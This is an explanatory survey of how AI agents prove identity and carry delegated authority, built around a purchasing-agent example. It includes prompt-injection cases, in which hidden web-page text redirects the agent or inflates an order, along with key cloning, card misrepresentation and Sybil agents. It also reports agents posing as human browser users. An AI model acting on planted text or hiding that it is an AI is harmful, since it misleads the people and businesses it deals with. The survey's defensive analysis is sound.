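SPIRE works best on servers that a company manages. Ganesan argues that workload identity fits developers' laptops poorly and has no place for a human approver. The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, is meant to serve both laptops and the cloud with a single protocol. It divides the work as follows:

- The agent is the model-driven program and everything it starts. The design treats all of it as untrusted.
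- The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections.
- The authenticator is a separate program with its own privileges. It keeps keys in secure hardware, checks each request against a mandate, and signs the request if the mandate permits it.
- The approver signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey.
- The relying party verifies the result. A company's identity provider may also apply its own policy.

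There are four kinds of key, and the model process cannot read any of them:

| Key | Where it is kept | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The approver's passkey device | Signs mandates and approvals | Long |
| Authenticator identity key | Secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | Secure hardware | Signs one agent's requests to one relying party | On a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
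| Evidence key | Secure hardware, apart from the credential keys | Signs the record of actions | Replaced at regular intervals |

If the agent has a separate credential key for each relying party, the key it uses with the supplier does not work at Ana's bank. Separate keys also let the supplier revoke the agent's access without affecting Ana's.

The supplier probably does not want to learn the attestation format of every chip and cloud. The authenticator therefore translates the evidence into one of four assurance levels, which a verifier appraises:

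- **AL0:** the key is in ordinary software.
- **AL1:** the key is in a platform's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
- **AL2:** the key is in dedicated secure hardware, but the software around it is not isolated.
- **AL3:** a trusted execution environment holds the key and isolates the agent's code, and the attestation covers the runtime.

An agent relying on SPIRE alone would normally rate AL1, and a laptop with a TPM could reach AL2. The supplier could accept price enquiries at AL1 and require AL2 for orders. Sending only the level also reveals less about the machine than sending detailed hardware evidence, which services could use to track a device from one service to the next. Ganesan considers this only a partial fix for tracking.

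The design's central rule is that the runtime, not the model, supplies the destination address. Passkeys already work this way: the browser supplies the site's address, so a person who falls for a fake site cannot use the real site's passkey there. Suppose hidden text on a web page persuades Ana's agent that the supplier has moved to a lookalike address. When the agent tries to place its order there, the runtime reads the address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The authenticator has no key for that address, so it cannot sign, and nothing the model writes can change that. The hidden text could still persuade the agent to order too many sensors from the real supplier, up to the mandate's limit.

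Each signature covers the destination, a fresh challenge from the supplier, the action, the assurance level, a hash of the mandate and a counter that must increase with every use. If someone cloned the key when the counter stood at 41, the clone could send request 42 and the supplier would accept it. When the genuine agent sent its own request 42, the supplier would notice that the counter had not increased and revoke the credential. The supplier can therefore detect a clone only after both copies have been used, which may be too late to stop the first fraudulent order.

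Ganesan has not built a full implementation or measured speed or usability, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan thinks the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two, but bases this on incident reports instead of tests. Ganesan plans to build versions for Linux, macOS and one cloud enclave, and to formally prove the main properties.

The design is weakest on ordinary computers. The authenticator should sign only for programs it launched, which it identifies by tracing parent processes and, on some systems, by checking code signatures. Because most desktop systems cannot attest which process requested a signature, this check runs as ordinary software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it. Malware that got past the check could request signatures from the chip. Requiring a fresh human approval for risky actions limits what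 the malware could do. Ganesan also suggests running agents in small virtual machines with their own attestation.

### What stays the same when the agent changes

A certificate ties a key to a name, but people may disagree about what the name refers to. Ana might use "the purchasing agent" to mean the assistant she configured in March, while SPIRE assigns that name to any process that matches a registration entry.

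Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four types of identity, each with its own typical evidence: for the model, a hash of its weights (the numbers it learns in training); for the configured agent, a hash of its instructions; for the workload, a SPIFFE credential; and for delegated authority, an access token. The table applies these types to five things that could happen to Ana's agent.

| Event | Same model? | Same configured agent? | Same workload? | Same delegated authority? |
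|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it to a second machine | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the company extends the grant to the copy |
| The company moves it to another host | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the company carries the grant over |
| Ana gives it a new prompt | Yes | No | Yes, if it keeps running | Yes, unless the grant specifies the prompt |
| The company upgrades its model | No | No | Often | Yes, unless the grant specifies the model |
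| Hostile text misleads it | Yes | Yes, unless it edits its own instructions | Yes | Yes |

If someone copies only an agent's weights and instructions, the copy has no key and must obtain one. An administrator who has registered the agent on both machines may have given both entries the same SPIFFE ID, in which case the supplier would see one name with two different keys. The supplier could later find out which copy ordered the sensors only if it had recorded the certificate as well as the name, or if the company had given each copy its own name.

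If someone copies a running agent along with its private key, both copies can make equally valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a running agent's uniqueness without tying the agent to hardware.

When an agent moves to another host, it normally gets a new key. The company can keep the old SPIFFE ID by registering it under the new machine's node service. In Ganesan's design, an agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud receives a new credential with limits no wider than before, and the old key stays in the laptop's chip. The old and new keys are mathematically unrelated, so in both cases the company's records link them to the same agent.

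Changing one sentence in a prompt could turn an agent that compares ten suppliers into one that buys from the first it finds. SPIRE would not detect the change if the prompt were in a file or database that the selectors don't cover. Attestation could detect it if the company included the prompt in the measurement, but people edit prompts often, and the verifier would need a new expected value after each edit. Ganesan mentions a draft called Prove-Transform-Verify that links an agent's identity to chip-based evidence about its model and policy.

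Many agents call a model that another company hosts, which is why AIMS shows the model as a separate component. In that case, attesting Ana's server would show which program sends questions to the model, but not which model answers them. The provider could replace the model without changing anything on the server. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, don't solve this because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

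**Hostile text** is the most dangerous of the five events, and it need not change any of the four identities. The web page with the instruction to order 4,000 sensors is more input to the agent. The same model runs with the same instructions in the same process, and Ana's grant still applies. Every credential remains valid, and every signature on the resulting order is genuine.

### Richer names and more lasting names

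One response is to put more information into the identity. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an Agent Identity Card that covers four attributes: who developed the agent, which code package it runs, who operates it, and where it is deployed. A registry checks these attributes and signs the card:

*card = Sign(registry's private key, agent's identifier ‖ agent's public key ‖ maximum permissions)*

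The symbol ‖ means the items are joined. The identifier is derived from the developer, the code package and the deployment context. The registry links the operator to the card through a login with a service such as Google or GitHub. Ana's supplier could thus learn that a known developer wrote the agent and that an operator with a verified login runs it, neither of which a SPIFFE ID alone would show.

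Zou and colleagues write that each attribute has its own verifiable signature. In their formula, however, the card has only one signature, the registry's, and the registry checks the hash of the code when it issues the card. The supplier must therefore trust the registry much as it would trust a certificate authority. Later changes to the code could go unnoticed. The hash covers a prompt only if the prompt is in the package, and it does not cover a model hosted elsewhere.

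The card's attributes stay the same when the agent replaces its key, so Ana's agent would keep its identity through routine key changes. But a software update changes the code hash and presumably the identifier derived from it. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves proofs and performance tests to later work.

It allows the key to be stored in a protected file, an operating system's key store or an enclave, and claims that the key never leaves a trusted boundary in any of these cases. For the protected file, this is true only if the agent and any malware run under a different account from the one that owns the file. The attack on Nx users succeeded because there was no such separation.

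*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) focuses more on names that last. An agent's name is often the web address where it runs, so moving it to a new cloud provider breaks every reference to it. Rodriguez proposes names such as `agent://company.example/purchasing/components/agent_01h...`, which contain the organisation that vouches for the agent (its trust root), a path describing what the agent does, and a unique identifier. A separate lookup system records where the agent currently runs, so when Ana's agent moves, only the lookup record changes.

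If the company gave Ana's agent a different job, such as approving invoices, the path would change and the company would have to issue a new identifier. The same applies if another organisation takes over responsibility for the agent. A new prompt or model doesn't require a new identifier as long as the path stays the same. Rodriguez acknowledges that auditors lose continuity when the path changes, because the scheme does not yet have a standard way to record that one agent succeeded another.

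Rodriguez showed that the paths could express all 369 tools in a sample from five agent frameworks without giving any two the same path. The claim that names survive a move rests on the design, not an experiment, which seems fair because the names normally contain no host address. The organisation signs a token containing the agent's name and abilities, and the verifier makes nine checks on it. A more serious limitation is that none of these checks requires the agent to prove that it holds a private key. Someone who copied the token could therefore use it until it expired, although the organisation can restrict it to particular recipients. Preventing this would require combining the name with a key-bound credential such as WIMSE's.

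*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee for platforms that host many agents per customer, handles continuity in almost the opposite way. Each agent gets an identifier that has no readable meaning and that the platform never reassigns. The agent's display name, groups and roles are separate properties. If Ana's agent moved from buying sensors to approving invoices, it would keep its identifier and the platform would update its roles. That preserves the audit trail, but a supplier that recognised the agent only by its identifier might not notice that its job had changed.

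Carleton gives agents no keys. The platform signs for all of them, because the people who create agents are usually not authorised to set up credentials with outside services, and in practice companies share one credential among many agents. This makes agents easy to create and tell apart, but the supplier must trust the platform to attribute each request to the right agent, and the signed statement is still a bearer credential. The draft is exploratory, with many sections unwritten, and does not represent Anthropic's position.

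### What a valid signature reveals about future behaviour

With good attestation, a valid signature can prove that a particular key signed a particular request, that the key is in secure hardware, and that the machine had loaded the expected software when it was measured. These facts concern the past, and even a complete description of Ana's agent would not determine its next action, because agents can behave differently on identical inputs. The agent could pass every check at 10:00, read a malicious page at 10:01 and sign an order for 4,000 sensors at 10:02 with the same key.

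In another example, from Oswal and Cadeddu, someone replaces one of the agent's software components with a compromised version. The identity system may still identify the agent correctly while the agent does something its operator never intended. A narrow attestation measurement might catch the replacement, but only if it covers that component and is repeated after the change.

Signatures can still help the supplier predict what an agent will do, because they link today's order to earlier ones. A year of sensible orders from the same agent is some reason to expect another. That evidence is weaker if the prompt or model changed last night, and under most of these schemes the supplier would not know about the change. A track record tied to a measured prompt and a specific model version would be better evidence, but it would start again with every upgrade, and it would not protect against a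 malicious page the agent had never encountered.

The supplier therefore has good reason to limit what an authenticated agent can do, even one with an excellent record. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the same applies to a perfectly aligned agent, because alignment is a property of the model, whereas authority depends on how people deploy it. The €10,000 limit on Ana's agent has to come from a grant that the supplier can check.

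## Recognising an agent from another organisation

Suppose Ana's agent signs the sensor order with its own private key and sends the matching public key with the order. The supplier can check the signature, but an impostor could generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second, write the name of Ana's company on an order, and pass the same check. The supplier also needs to know that the public key belongs to an agent that Ana's company operates. It can't work this out from the order alone, so someone it has reason to believe must vouch for it.

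If Ana's company already has an account with the supplier, an employee could register the agent's public key there by hand. This may be the best solution for two companies that trade regularly, but it doesn't help if the agent has only just found the supplier. Engineers have proposed several ways to avoid the manual step. They differ mainly in who vouches for the key.

### Identity providers that accept each other

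The most familiar method is federation, in which two organisations agree to accept some of the statements that each other's identity systems sign. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, apply it to agents. In their design, each trust domain has trust anchors, which are the public keys it accepts as starting points for checking credentials. It also has a gateway that controls traffic to other domains. Ana's order would go through roughly as follows:

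1. The two companies make an agreement. The supplier adds the public key of the company's credential issuer to its trust anchors and decides which statements it will accept from that issuer. (For SPIFFE certificates, this means importing the company's authority certificates.)
2. Ana's agent presents its internal credential to the gateway and states what it wants to do.
3. The gateway applies company policy and has an authorization server exchange the credential for an access token that works only in the supplier's domain. ID-JAG, a proposed token for such exchanges, also identifies the user.
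4. The agent sends the order with the token and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The supplier checks the issuer, the limits in the token and whether the credential is still valid. Both sides keep records.

If these checks succeed, the supplier knows that the company's identity system recognises the agent. That is strong evidence if the supplier knows the company, but it depends on the security of a system the supplier does not run. An intruder who controls the company's issuer can create valid credentials for agents that nobody at the company knows about. The supplier can limit the harm by accepting the issuer's credentials only for that company's agents.

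The need for an agreement is the bigger obstacle. To accept each other's agents directly, 1,000 companies would need 499,500 pairwise agreements. A central hub would reduce this to 1,000, but every company would then have to accept the hub. King and colleagues doubt that a universal identity scheme is practical, and recommend identities that are valid within a defined namespace, with explicit trust relationships between domains. Their March 2026 text was an individual proposal without the backing of a working group, and was due to expire in September.

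Without federation, an agent's identity may mean nothing outside its operator's directory. If a software vendor sold the same purchasing agent to 200 companies, the agent might have 200 unrelated directory entries, and a supplier could not tell that the entries referred to the same product. Renting directories from the same cloud provider does not solve this by itself, because the provider normally keeps each customer's directory separate until administrators connect them.

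### Web requests signed under a domain name

Web Bot Auth requires no prior agreement. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request, and identifies the agent by a web address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF working-group draft dated 1 September, specifies the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for their owners, and Major at Google.

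Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network addresses or by the User-Agent, a line in which the visiting software states its own name. Anyone can copy a User-Agent. Network addresses are harder to fake, but cloud customers share and exchange them. With Web Bot Auth, the procedure for Ana's agent would be:

1. Ana's company publishes the agent's public key in a directory at a standard location under its domain, `company.example`.
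2. The agent's software adds three headers to the order. They contain the address of the directory, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature. The list also includes the time of signing, an expiry time and a hash of the public key.
3. The supplier fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. The website's ordinary certificate shows that the directory came from `company.example`.
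4. The supplier finds the key with the matching hash and checks the signature and its expiry time.
5. It saves the key for later requests and decides whether to allow, limit or block agents that use this address.

The supplier now knows that someone holding a key published under `company.example` signed the request. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The supplier can infer a great deal from the domain name if it has sent invoices to `company.example` for years, but very little if someone registered the domain yesterday. An impostor could register `company-purchasing.example`, publish a key there and pass every check.

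The signature may also cover less than the supplier expects. The draft requires it to cover only the supplier's host name and the address of the directory. Anyone who finds such a signature in a log could attach it to a different order to the same supplier until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The supplier can detect a change from 400 sensors to 4,000 only if the agent also signs a hash of the request's contents. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A supplier that takes orders should therefore require the hash, and can respond to a request without it by asking for a new signature that covers it.

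Searching saved keys by hash alone is an easy programming mistake that would undo the protection. An attacker could publish a key under `attacker.example` and visit the supplier, which would save the key. The attacker could then sign an order with the same key but give `company.example` as the directory. The supplier's software would find the saved key, accept the signature and attribute the order to Ana's company. The company could not detect this, because the supplier would never contact its directory. The draft therefore requires software to look up the address and the key together.

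The signature may also not show the supplier which customer sent an order, because under the draft, the provider of an automated service is expected to own the signing key. If Ana used an agent hosted by a large AI company, the supplier could identify only that company from the signature.

Adoption appears to have started slowly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 agents it documented, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests. Six explicitly imitated a person using the Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The index came out in February, before the current draft. Meunier and Major list signing software in several programming languages, and software that checks signatures for Cloudflare's platform and the Caddy and Apache web servers, but this does not show how many agents or sites use it.

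As long as few agents sign their requests, the supplier learns nothing from a missing signature, because the sender could be a person, a legitimate agent running older software, or an attacker.

### Signed agent cards

An A2A Agent Card lists an agent's name, skills, web address and login methods. An agent normally reads the card of an agent it wants to call. Cards therefore help Ana's agent find the supplier more than they help the supplier recognise Ana's agent, but the supplier could still ask Ana's company for its agent's card.

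A2A allows the operator to sign the card. To check it, the supplier downloads the card, converts it to a standard form so that differences in spacing don't affect the hash, obtains the signer's public key and verifies the signature. The supplier still has to establish that the key belongs to the operator. It has to get the key from a domain, certificate or registry that it already has reason to trust, because an impostor's card may link to the impostor's own key.

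Even with the right key, the description is still the operator's own claim. Ana's company could sign a card that presents its agent as an expert in industrial electronics, and the signature check would succeed even if the agent had never bought a sensor. Signing also would not prevent the name collisions that Kumar tested, because two operators can each sign a card with the same name.

An operator can profit from a false description when another agent uses the cards to assign work. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to win most of the tasks without breaking any identity check. King and colleagues recommend treating advertised capabilities as untrusted until the recipient has verified them. A signed card still gives the supplier evidence of what the operator claimed, which could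 be useful in a dispute.

### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without a central provider. Anyone can look it up to find a DID document, which contains the owner's public keys. A verifiable credential is a statement about the owner that someone else, the issuer, has signed. For example, a chamber of commerce could sign a credential stating that a certain DID belongs to an agent operated by Ana's company.

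Without a credential, a DID lets the supplier recognise a returning agent but not find out whose agent it is. Some DIDs include a domain name and so depend on whoever controls the domain. Others are derived directly from a public key, so they avoid that dependence, but the owner can't replace the key without changing the DID.

#### AgentDID

Xu and colleagues built AgentDID to let agents from different organisations authenticate each other in this way. The setup for Ana's agent would have three steps:

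1. Ana's company generates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages. If someone steals the operational key, the company can still replace it.
2. The company registers the DID on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly, and lists both public keys in the DID document.
3. The agent asks issuers for credentials. An issuer confirms that the company controls the agent, tests the tools the agent claims to have, and may run a benchmark. It identifies the underlying model by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text, which works only if the model produces one.

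When the agent later contacts the supplier, the supplier sends a random number. The agent signs this number together with its credentials and returns the result. The supplier looks up the agent's DID on the blockchain and checks that:

- the signature matches the operational key;
- the random number is the one it just sent;
- every issuer is on the supplier's list of trusted issuers;
- each issuer's signature is valid;
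- the credentials describe this agent and have not expired.

AgentDID then tests the agent's current condition. In one test, the agent has to summarise a new text, look up the date and calculate a hash before a deadline. This shows that the agent is online and its tools work. In the other test, both sides hash their record of the conversation and compare the results, so the supplier can tell if the agent has lost part of it. Neither test reveals what the agent intends to do. An agent could probably pass the first test by forwarding the task to a more capable agent and returning its answer.

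Xu and colleagues registered 100 identities on an Ethereum test network. Registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network, at average prices from December 2024 to November 2025. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds and barely changed as the number of pairs of agents running it at once rose from one to 50.

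These delays are acceptable for a €10,000 order but would be more annoying when an agent needs quick prices from 50 suppliers. The cost is also small, unless the company gives every short-lived copy of an agent its own DID. At 1,000 new copies a day, that would cost $880 a day. In the experiment, the system handled 50 pairs on one machine, which is encouraging but far short of the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind.

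The AgentDID paper describes its system as "trustless", but the supplier still needs its list of trusted issuers, and the paper's security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly. If Ana's company had credentials from an issuer the supplier had never heard of, the supplier would have to reject the credentials even though all the signatures were valid, because an impostor could create its own issuer.

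*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so a thousand DIDs could all belong to one party. An attacker who compromises a trusted issuer could also have it certify an agent whose model the attacker has secretly replaced. The paper's framework adds checks on the agent's behaviour and ties each agent to a responsible human.

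#### NostrAgent

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) gives the operator more control. It uses Nostr, a network of servers called relays that store and forward signed messages, and does not need a blockchain or a registration authority. Ana's company would sign a declaration containing the agent's name, its capabilities, the operator's public key and any MCP or A2A addresses, and send it to several relays. A relay could refuse to carry the declaration but could not forge one.

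The declaration also contains the hash of the agent's next public key. The company generates this key in advance and stores its private half separately from the current key. A thief who steals the current key cannot replace it with their own, because their key will not match the published hash. The agent therefore keeps its identity and reputation when the company replaces the key.

Once the supplier has the signed records, it can check them offline. Larsen and Moghaddam measured this check at under a millisecond in their Python prototype, compared with several seconds for AgentDID's blockchain lookups. They also identified 19 ways the system might fail. They tested the prototype against 17, all of which it passed, addressed one by analysis, and disclosed one as a limitation of the architecture.

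Relays do not synchronise with each other, so someone with the right private key could show the supplier one declaration through one relay and show a bank a conflicting declaration through another. NostrAgent has no global log that would expose the conflict. KERI, an older system, uses additional servers as witnesses to detect such conflicts, but Larsen and Moghaddam left witnesses out to keep the infrastructure simple.

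Researchers compared ten approaches on seven criteria, and only NostrAgent received full marks on six of the criteria. This is not surprising, because they chose the criteria to match the gaps that NostrAgent was meant to fill. They present their comparison table as a record of trade-offs, not a ranking.

The supplier cannot recognise the operator from the operator's control alone. It still has to learn that a certain public key belongs to Ana's company, perhaps from the company's website. NostrAgent lets agents vouch for each other, which could help a newcomer, but the supplier then has to decide whether to believe the agents that vouch.

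The table compares what each method would offer the supplier.

| Method | What the supplier needs first | What a successful check shows | Main point of failure | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | An agreement with Ana's company and its issuer's public key | The company's identity system recognises the agent | The companies have no agreement, or an intruder controls the issuer | Established for people and ordinary programs; rules for agents are still drafts |
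| Web Bot Auth | A way to judge the domain name | Someone with a key published under that domain signed the request | A lookalike domain, or a signature that doesn't cover the order | Working-group draft; one of 30 agents signed requests in the 2025 index |
| Signed A2A card | The signer's public key from another source | The key's holder signed this description | The description is false | Optional part of A2A |
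| AgentDID | A list of trusted issuers | The agent holds the key, and a listed issuer vouched for its attributes | The issuer is unknown, careless or compromised | Prototype on a test network |
| NostrAgent | The operator's public key from another source | The operator's key vouches for the agent | The operator is unknown, or relays carry conflicting declarations | Prototype |

### The missing common issuer

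All of these methods become easier if the supplier and Ana's company already accept the same authority, as members of a payment network do. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This works because they had all joined Mastercard's network and accepted its rules.

Nobody has that position on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August study by Australia's Gradient Institute, concludes that the standards for decentralized identifiers and credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted issuer exists to give agents' credentials meaning. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but it has no incentive to vouch for an agent that Ana's company runs on its own server, and nobody can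 force Ana's company to join a particular scheme.

The closest precedent Reid and colleagues find is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that automatically issues free certificates for websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They write that agents have no equivalent and that no single party has both the standing and the funding to create one. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise it, but say none has taken this on.

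The comparison is helpful, but Let's Encrypt had an easier job. Before issuing a certificate for `company.example`, it only has to confirm that the applicant controls that domain, for instance by asking them to place a random value on the website. A computer can do this in seconds. Let's Encrypt does not check who the applicant is or whether they are honest, so fraudulent websites can get certificates too. It also joined a working system in which everyone used domain names and browser makers decided which certificate authorities to accept. Agents have no comparable naming system, and no small group of software makers decides which issuers of agent credentials to accept.

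This gives the supplier two problems. The first, connecting a key to a domain, is already easy to solve. Web Bot Auth uses the certificates that websites already have. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) suggest giving each agent its own subdomain and certificate, though they note that domain registrars then become the central parties.

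Linking the domain to a company that will take responsibility for the agent is much harder to automate. An issuer might need to inspect business records, confirm that Ana's company approved the agent and respond to complaints. A "Let's Encrypt for agents" would probably be neither free nor instant if it did this work, but would add little to what Web Bot Auth provides without it.

*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes an attempt to build a shared authority through a network with separate roles. A governance body decides which organisations may take part. Registrars check the evidence that applicants submit, and a central service called Root accepts and signs the identities. Discovery services return only accepted agents, and only in the subject areas those agents may cover. The supplier could then check Root's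 signature before dealing with Ana's agent.

This is useful to organisations that accept the same Root. The design allows several trust domains, each with its own Root, but leaves the links between them to future specifications. If Ana's company and the supplier joined different domains, their authorities would again need an agreement. OpenAgenet has a prototype and a public pilot.

Even a single government may lack a common system for identifying agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that the government had no unified identity system across agencies and planned to start testing tools in the autumn, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026). He said that controlling agents' access would succeed only if agencies "start with a common identity system", which the article compares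 to a digital birth certificate for each agent. The government can order its agencies to cooperate, but the supplier and Ana's company share no such authority.

### Who should control recognition?

Some people working on agent identity would not want a dominant issuer even if someone could build one, because of concerns about power and privacy.

The case for a central issuer is strongest against a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many independent ones. Suppose a dishonest buyer creates four agents, and three of them report that the fourth always pays its bills. A supplier that counts favourable reports would be misled, even if every report had a valid signature. If an issuer tied all four agents to one person or company, the supplier could ignore the reports.

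On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the number of agents was clearly a poor guide to the number of independent opinions. Reid and colleagues cite research that linked more than 1.5 million agents there to only about 17,000 people. These people were not necessarily all attackers, because one person may have good reasons to run many agents.

A common issuer would also make blocking more effective. If the supplier blocks an agent under Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator can register another domain and return. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say their protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. An issuer that gave each person or company only one basic credential could make the block last and tell the supplier whom to contact about damage.

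But the same issuer could shut people out. Reid and colleagues point out that checks to ensure each person gets only one credential often depend on state documents, phone numbers or payment cards, and are hard to scale. Someone without accepted documents might not get a credential. If Ana ran a two-person workshop, she might not be able to afford the audit and legal department that a large company can. The issuer could also favour its own agents or withdraw a competitor's credential.

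Critics can point to the blocking of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which routes more than 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the following months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers.

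The sites had an understandable reason, since AI crawlers sent them few visitors for the number of pages they fetched. The same paper reports Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Ana's agent is different because it visits the supplier to buy something. But a default rule at a company the size of Cloudflare could affect it at thousands of suppliers before any of them had considered whether to allow agents like hers.

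Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a domain publish a key without asking permission, so it does not give Cloudflare this power. The draft also lets sites decide how to treat unsigned requests, and gives them no grounds for treating those requests differently. Even with an open protocol, there is a risk that many sites will leave that decision to the same few intermediaries, which may accept only agents on their own lists.

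**Privacy** is the other objection. If Ana's agent presents the same identifier everywhere, suppliers can compare their records. If one has an order for 400 sensors and another has an order for 400 motors, they might work out what the company plans to build. For an agent that acts for a private person, the combined records could reveal an illness or a job search. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual can be used for tracking. They suggest keys that represent a role or a company, and advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless they are strictly necessary. This advice helps an employee like Ana more than a person who runs an agent at home, because that person's domain may have only one user.

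A pseudonymous key offers more privacy. In February, Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group whether to adopt Signature-Key, a proposed header that would let an agent send its public key with a request without giving a name. The header also supports keys with certificates and keys published at a web address. With a pseudonymous key, the supplier could recognise a returning customer without learning who it was, and the agent could use a different key at every site. But the supplier could not tell whether ten new keys belonged to ten customers or one, or confirm that any of them belonged to Ana's company.

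Selective disclosure is meant to keep the benefits of an issuer while revealing less. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend a signature scheme called BBS for this. An issuer signs a credential containing several facts, such as the company's name, country and credit rating. Ana's agent can then derive a proof that reveals only the credit rating and still shows that the issuer signed it. The agent makes a new proof for each supplier, and the proofs themselves contain nothing that would let two suppliers match them.

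This has several limits:

- The supplier still has to trust the issuer, so selective disclosure does not solve the problem of the missing one.
- The facts that the agent reveals may identify the company anyway, especially if few companies share them. Network addresses and the timing of requests can also give it away.
- If nobody can link the proofs, the supplier cannot easily count or block the agents behind them. Some schemes respond by giving each holder one fixed pseudonym per site, but an issuer then has to prevent people from collecting several credentials.
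- The rest of the system must not reveal a permanent identifier. AgentDID looks up the same DID on a public blockchain each time, and Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

Selective disclosure would therefore be most useful while Ana's agent compares prices, when a supplier may only need to know that the enquiry comes from a creditworthy business. Once the agent places the order, the supplier needs a name for the invoice and an address to deliver the sensors to.

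## Carrying a person's authority through a chain of agents

After the supplier recognises an agent from Ana's company, it still has to find out whether the agent is acting for Ana and what she allowed it to do. This is harder when the agent hands part of the job to other agents, because the agent that places the order may never have dealt with Ana.

### One step, from Ana to her agent

OAuth's standard tool for passing authority along is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693. A program sends an authorization server a token it already has and receives a new one for a particular service. In simplified form, Ana's agent might send this request to her company's server:

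```
subject_token: Ana's token
actor_token:   the purchasing agent's token
audience:      the supplier
scope:         quotes orders
```

The subject is the person on whose behalf the agent asks, and the actor is the party that will use the new token. If both tokens are valid and company policy allows the request, the server signs a new token. Without its expiry time and a few other details, it might look like this:

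```
{
  "iss":   "login.company.example",
  "aud":   "supplier.example",
  "sub":   "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "quotes orders",
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

A supplier that accepts tokens from this server can see that the purchasing agent is acting for Ana and is allowed to request quotes and place orders. This is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and uses some of Ana's rights.

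If the agent had sent only Ana's token, the new token would have no `act` field, and the agent would be impersonating Ana. Jones and colleagues use "impersonation" as a neutral term. A company may choose impersonation and still restrict the token to one purpose, a few minutes or a single use. But the supplier would see only Ana, as it would if the agent had logged in with her password. The agent can't guarantee delegation, because the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

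Two optional checks make the exchange safer. Ana's token can contain a `may_act` field that names a party allowed to act for her, so the server can reject requests from other agents. The server can also authenticate the program making the request. If it doesn't, anyone who steals a token may be able to exchange it for tokens that work elsewhere.

Tokens often also contain a client ID, which is easy to confuse with the actor. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes keeping three identifiers separate: the client ID for the registered software, `sub` for the person who gave the authority, and `act` for the party using it. If Ana's agent ran on a platform that had registered once for all its customers' agents, the client ID would identify only the platform.

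### Letting the company decide where an agent may go

With ordinary OAuth, Ana would approve her agent's access on a consent page at each supplier, and her company's identity provider would not see these connections. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) puts the identity provider in the middle. According to Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an exchange would go like this:

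1. Ana logs in to the agent through her company's identity provider, and the agent receives an ID token.
2. The agent sends the ID token to the provider and asks for access to the supplier, listing the permissions it wants.
3. The provider applies rules that the company's administrators have set. It can refuse, or grant only some of the permissions. If it agrees, it signs an ID-JAG that names Ana, the agent's registration with the supplier, the supplier's authorization server and the permissions.
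4. The agent authenticates itself to the supplier's authorization server and presents the ID-JAG. That server applies its own rules, which may narrow the permissions further, and issues an access token.
5. The agent uses the access token to place the order.

So an administrator could allow purchasing agents to reach only ten approved suppliers. Each supplier still issues its own access tokens and can refuse any request. But Ana no longer sees a consent page at the supplier, so the company's rules replace her decision about each supplier.

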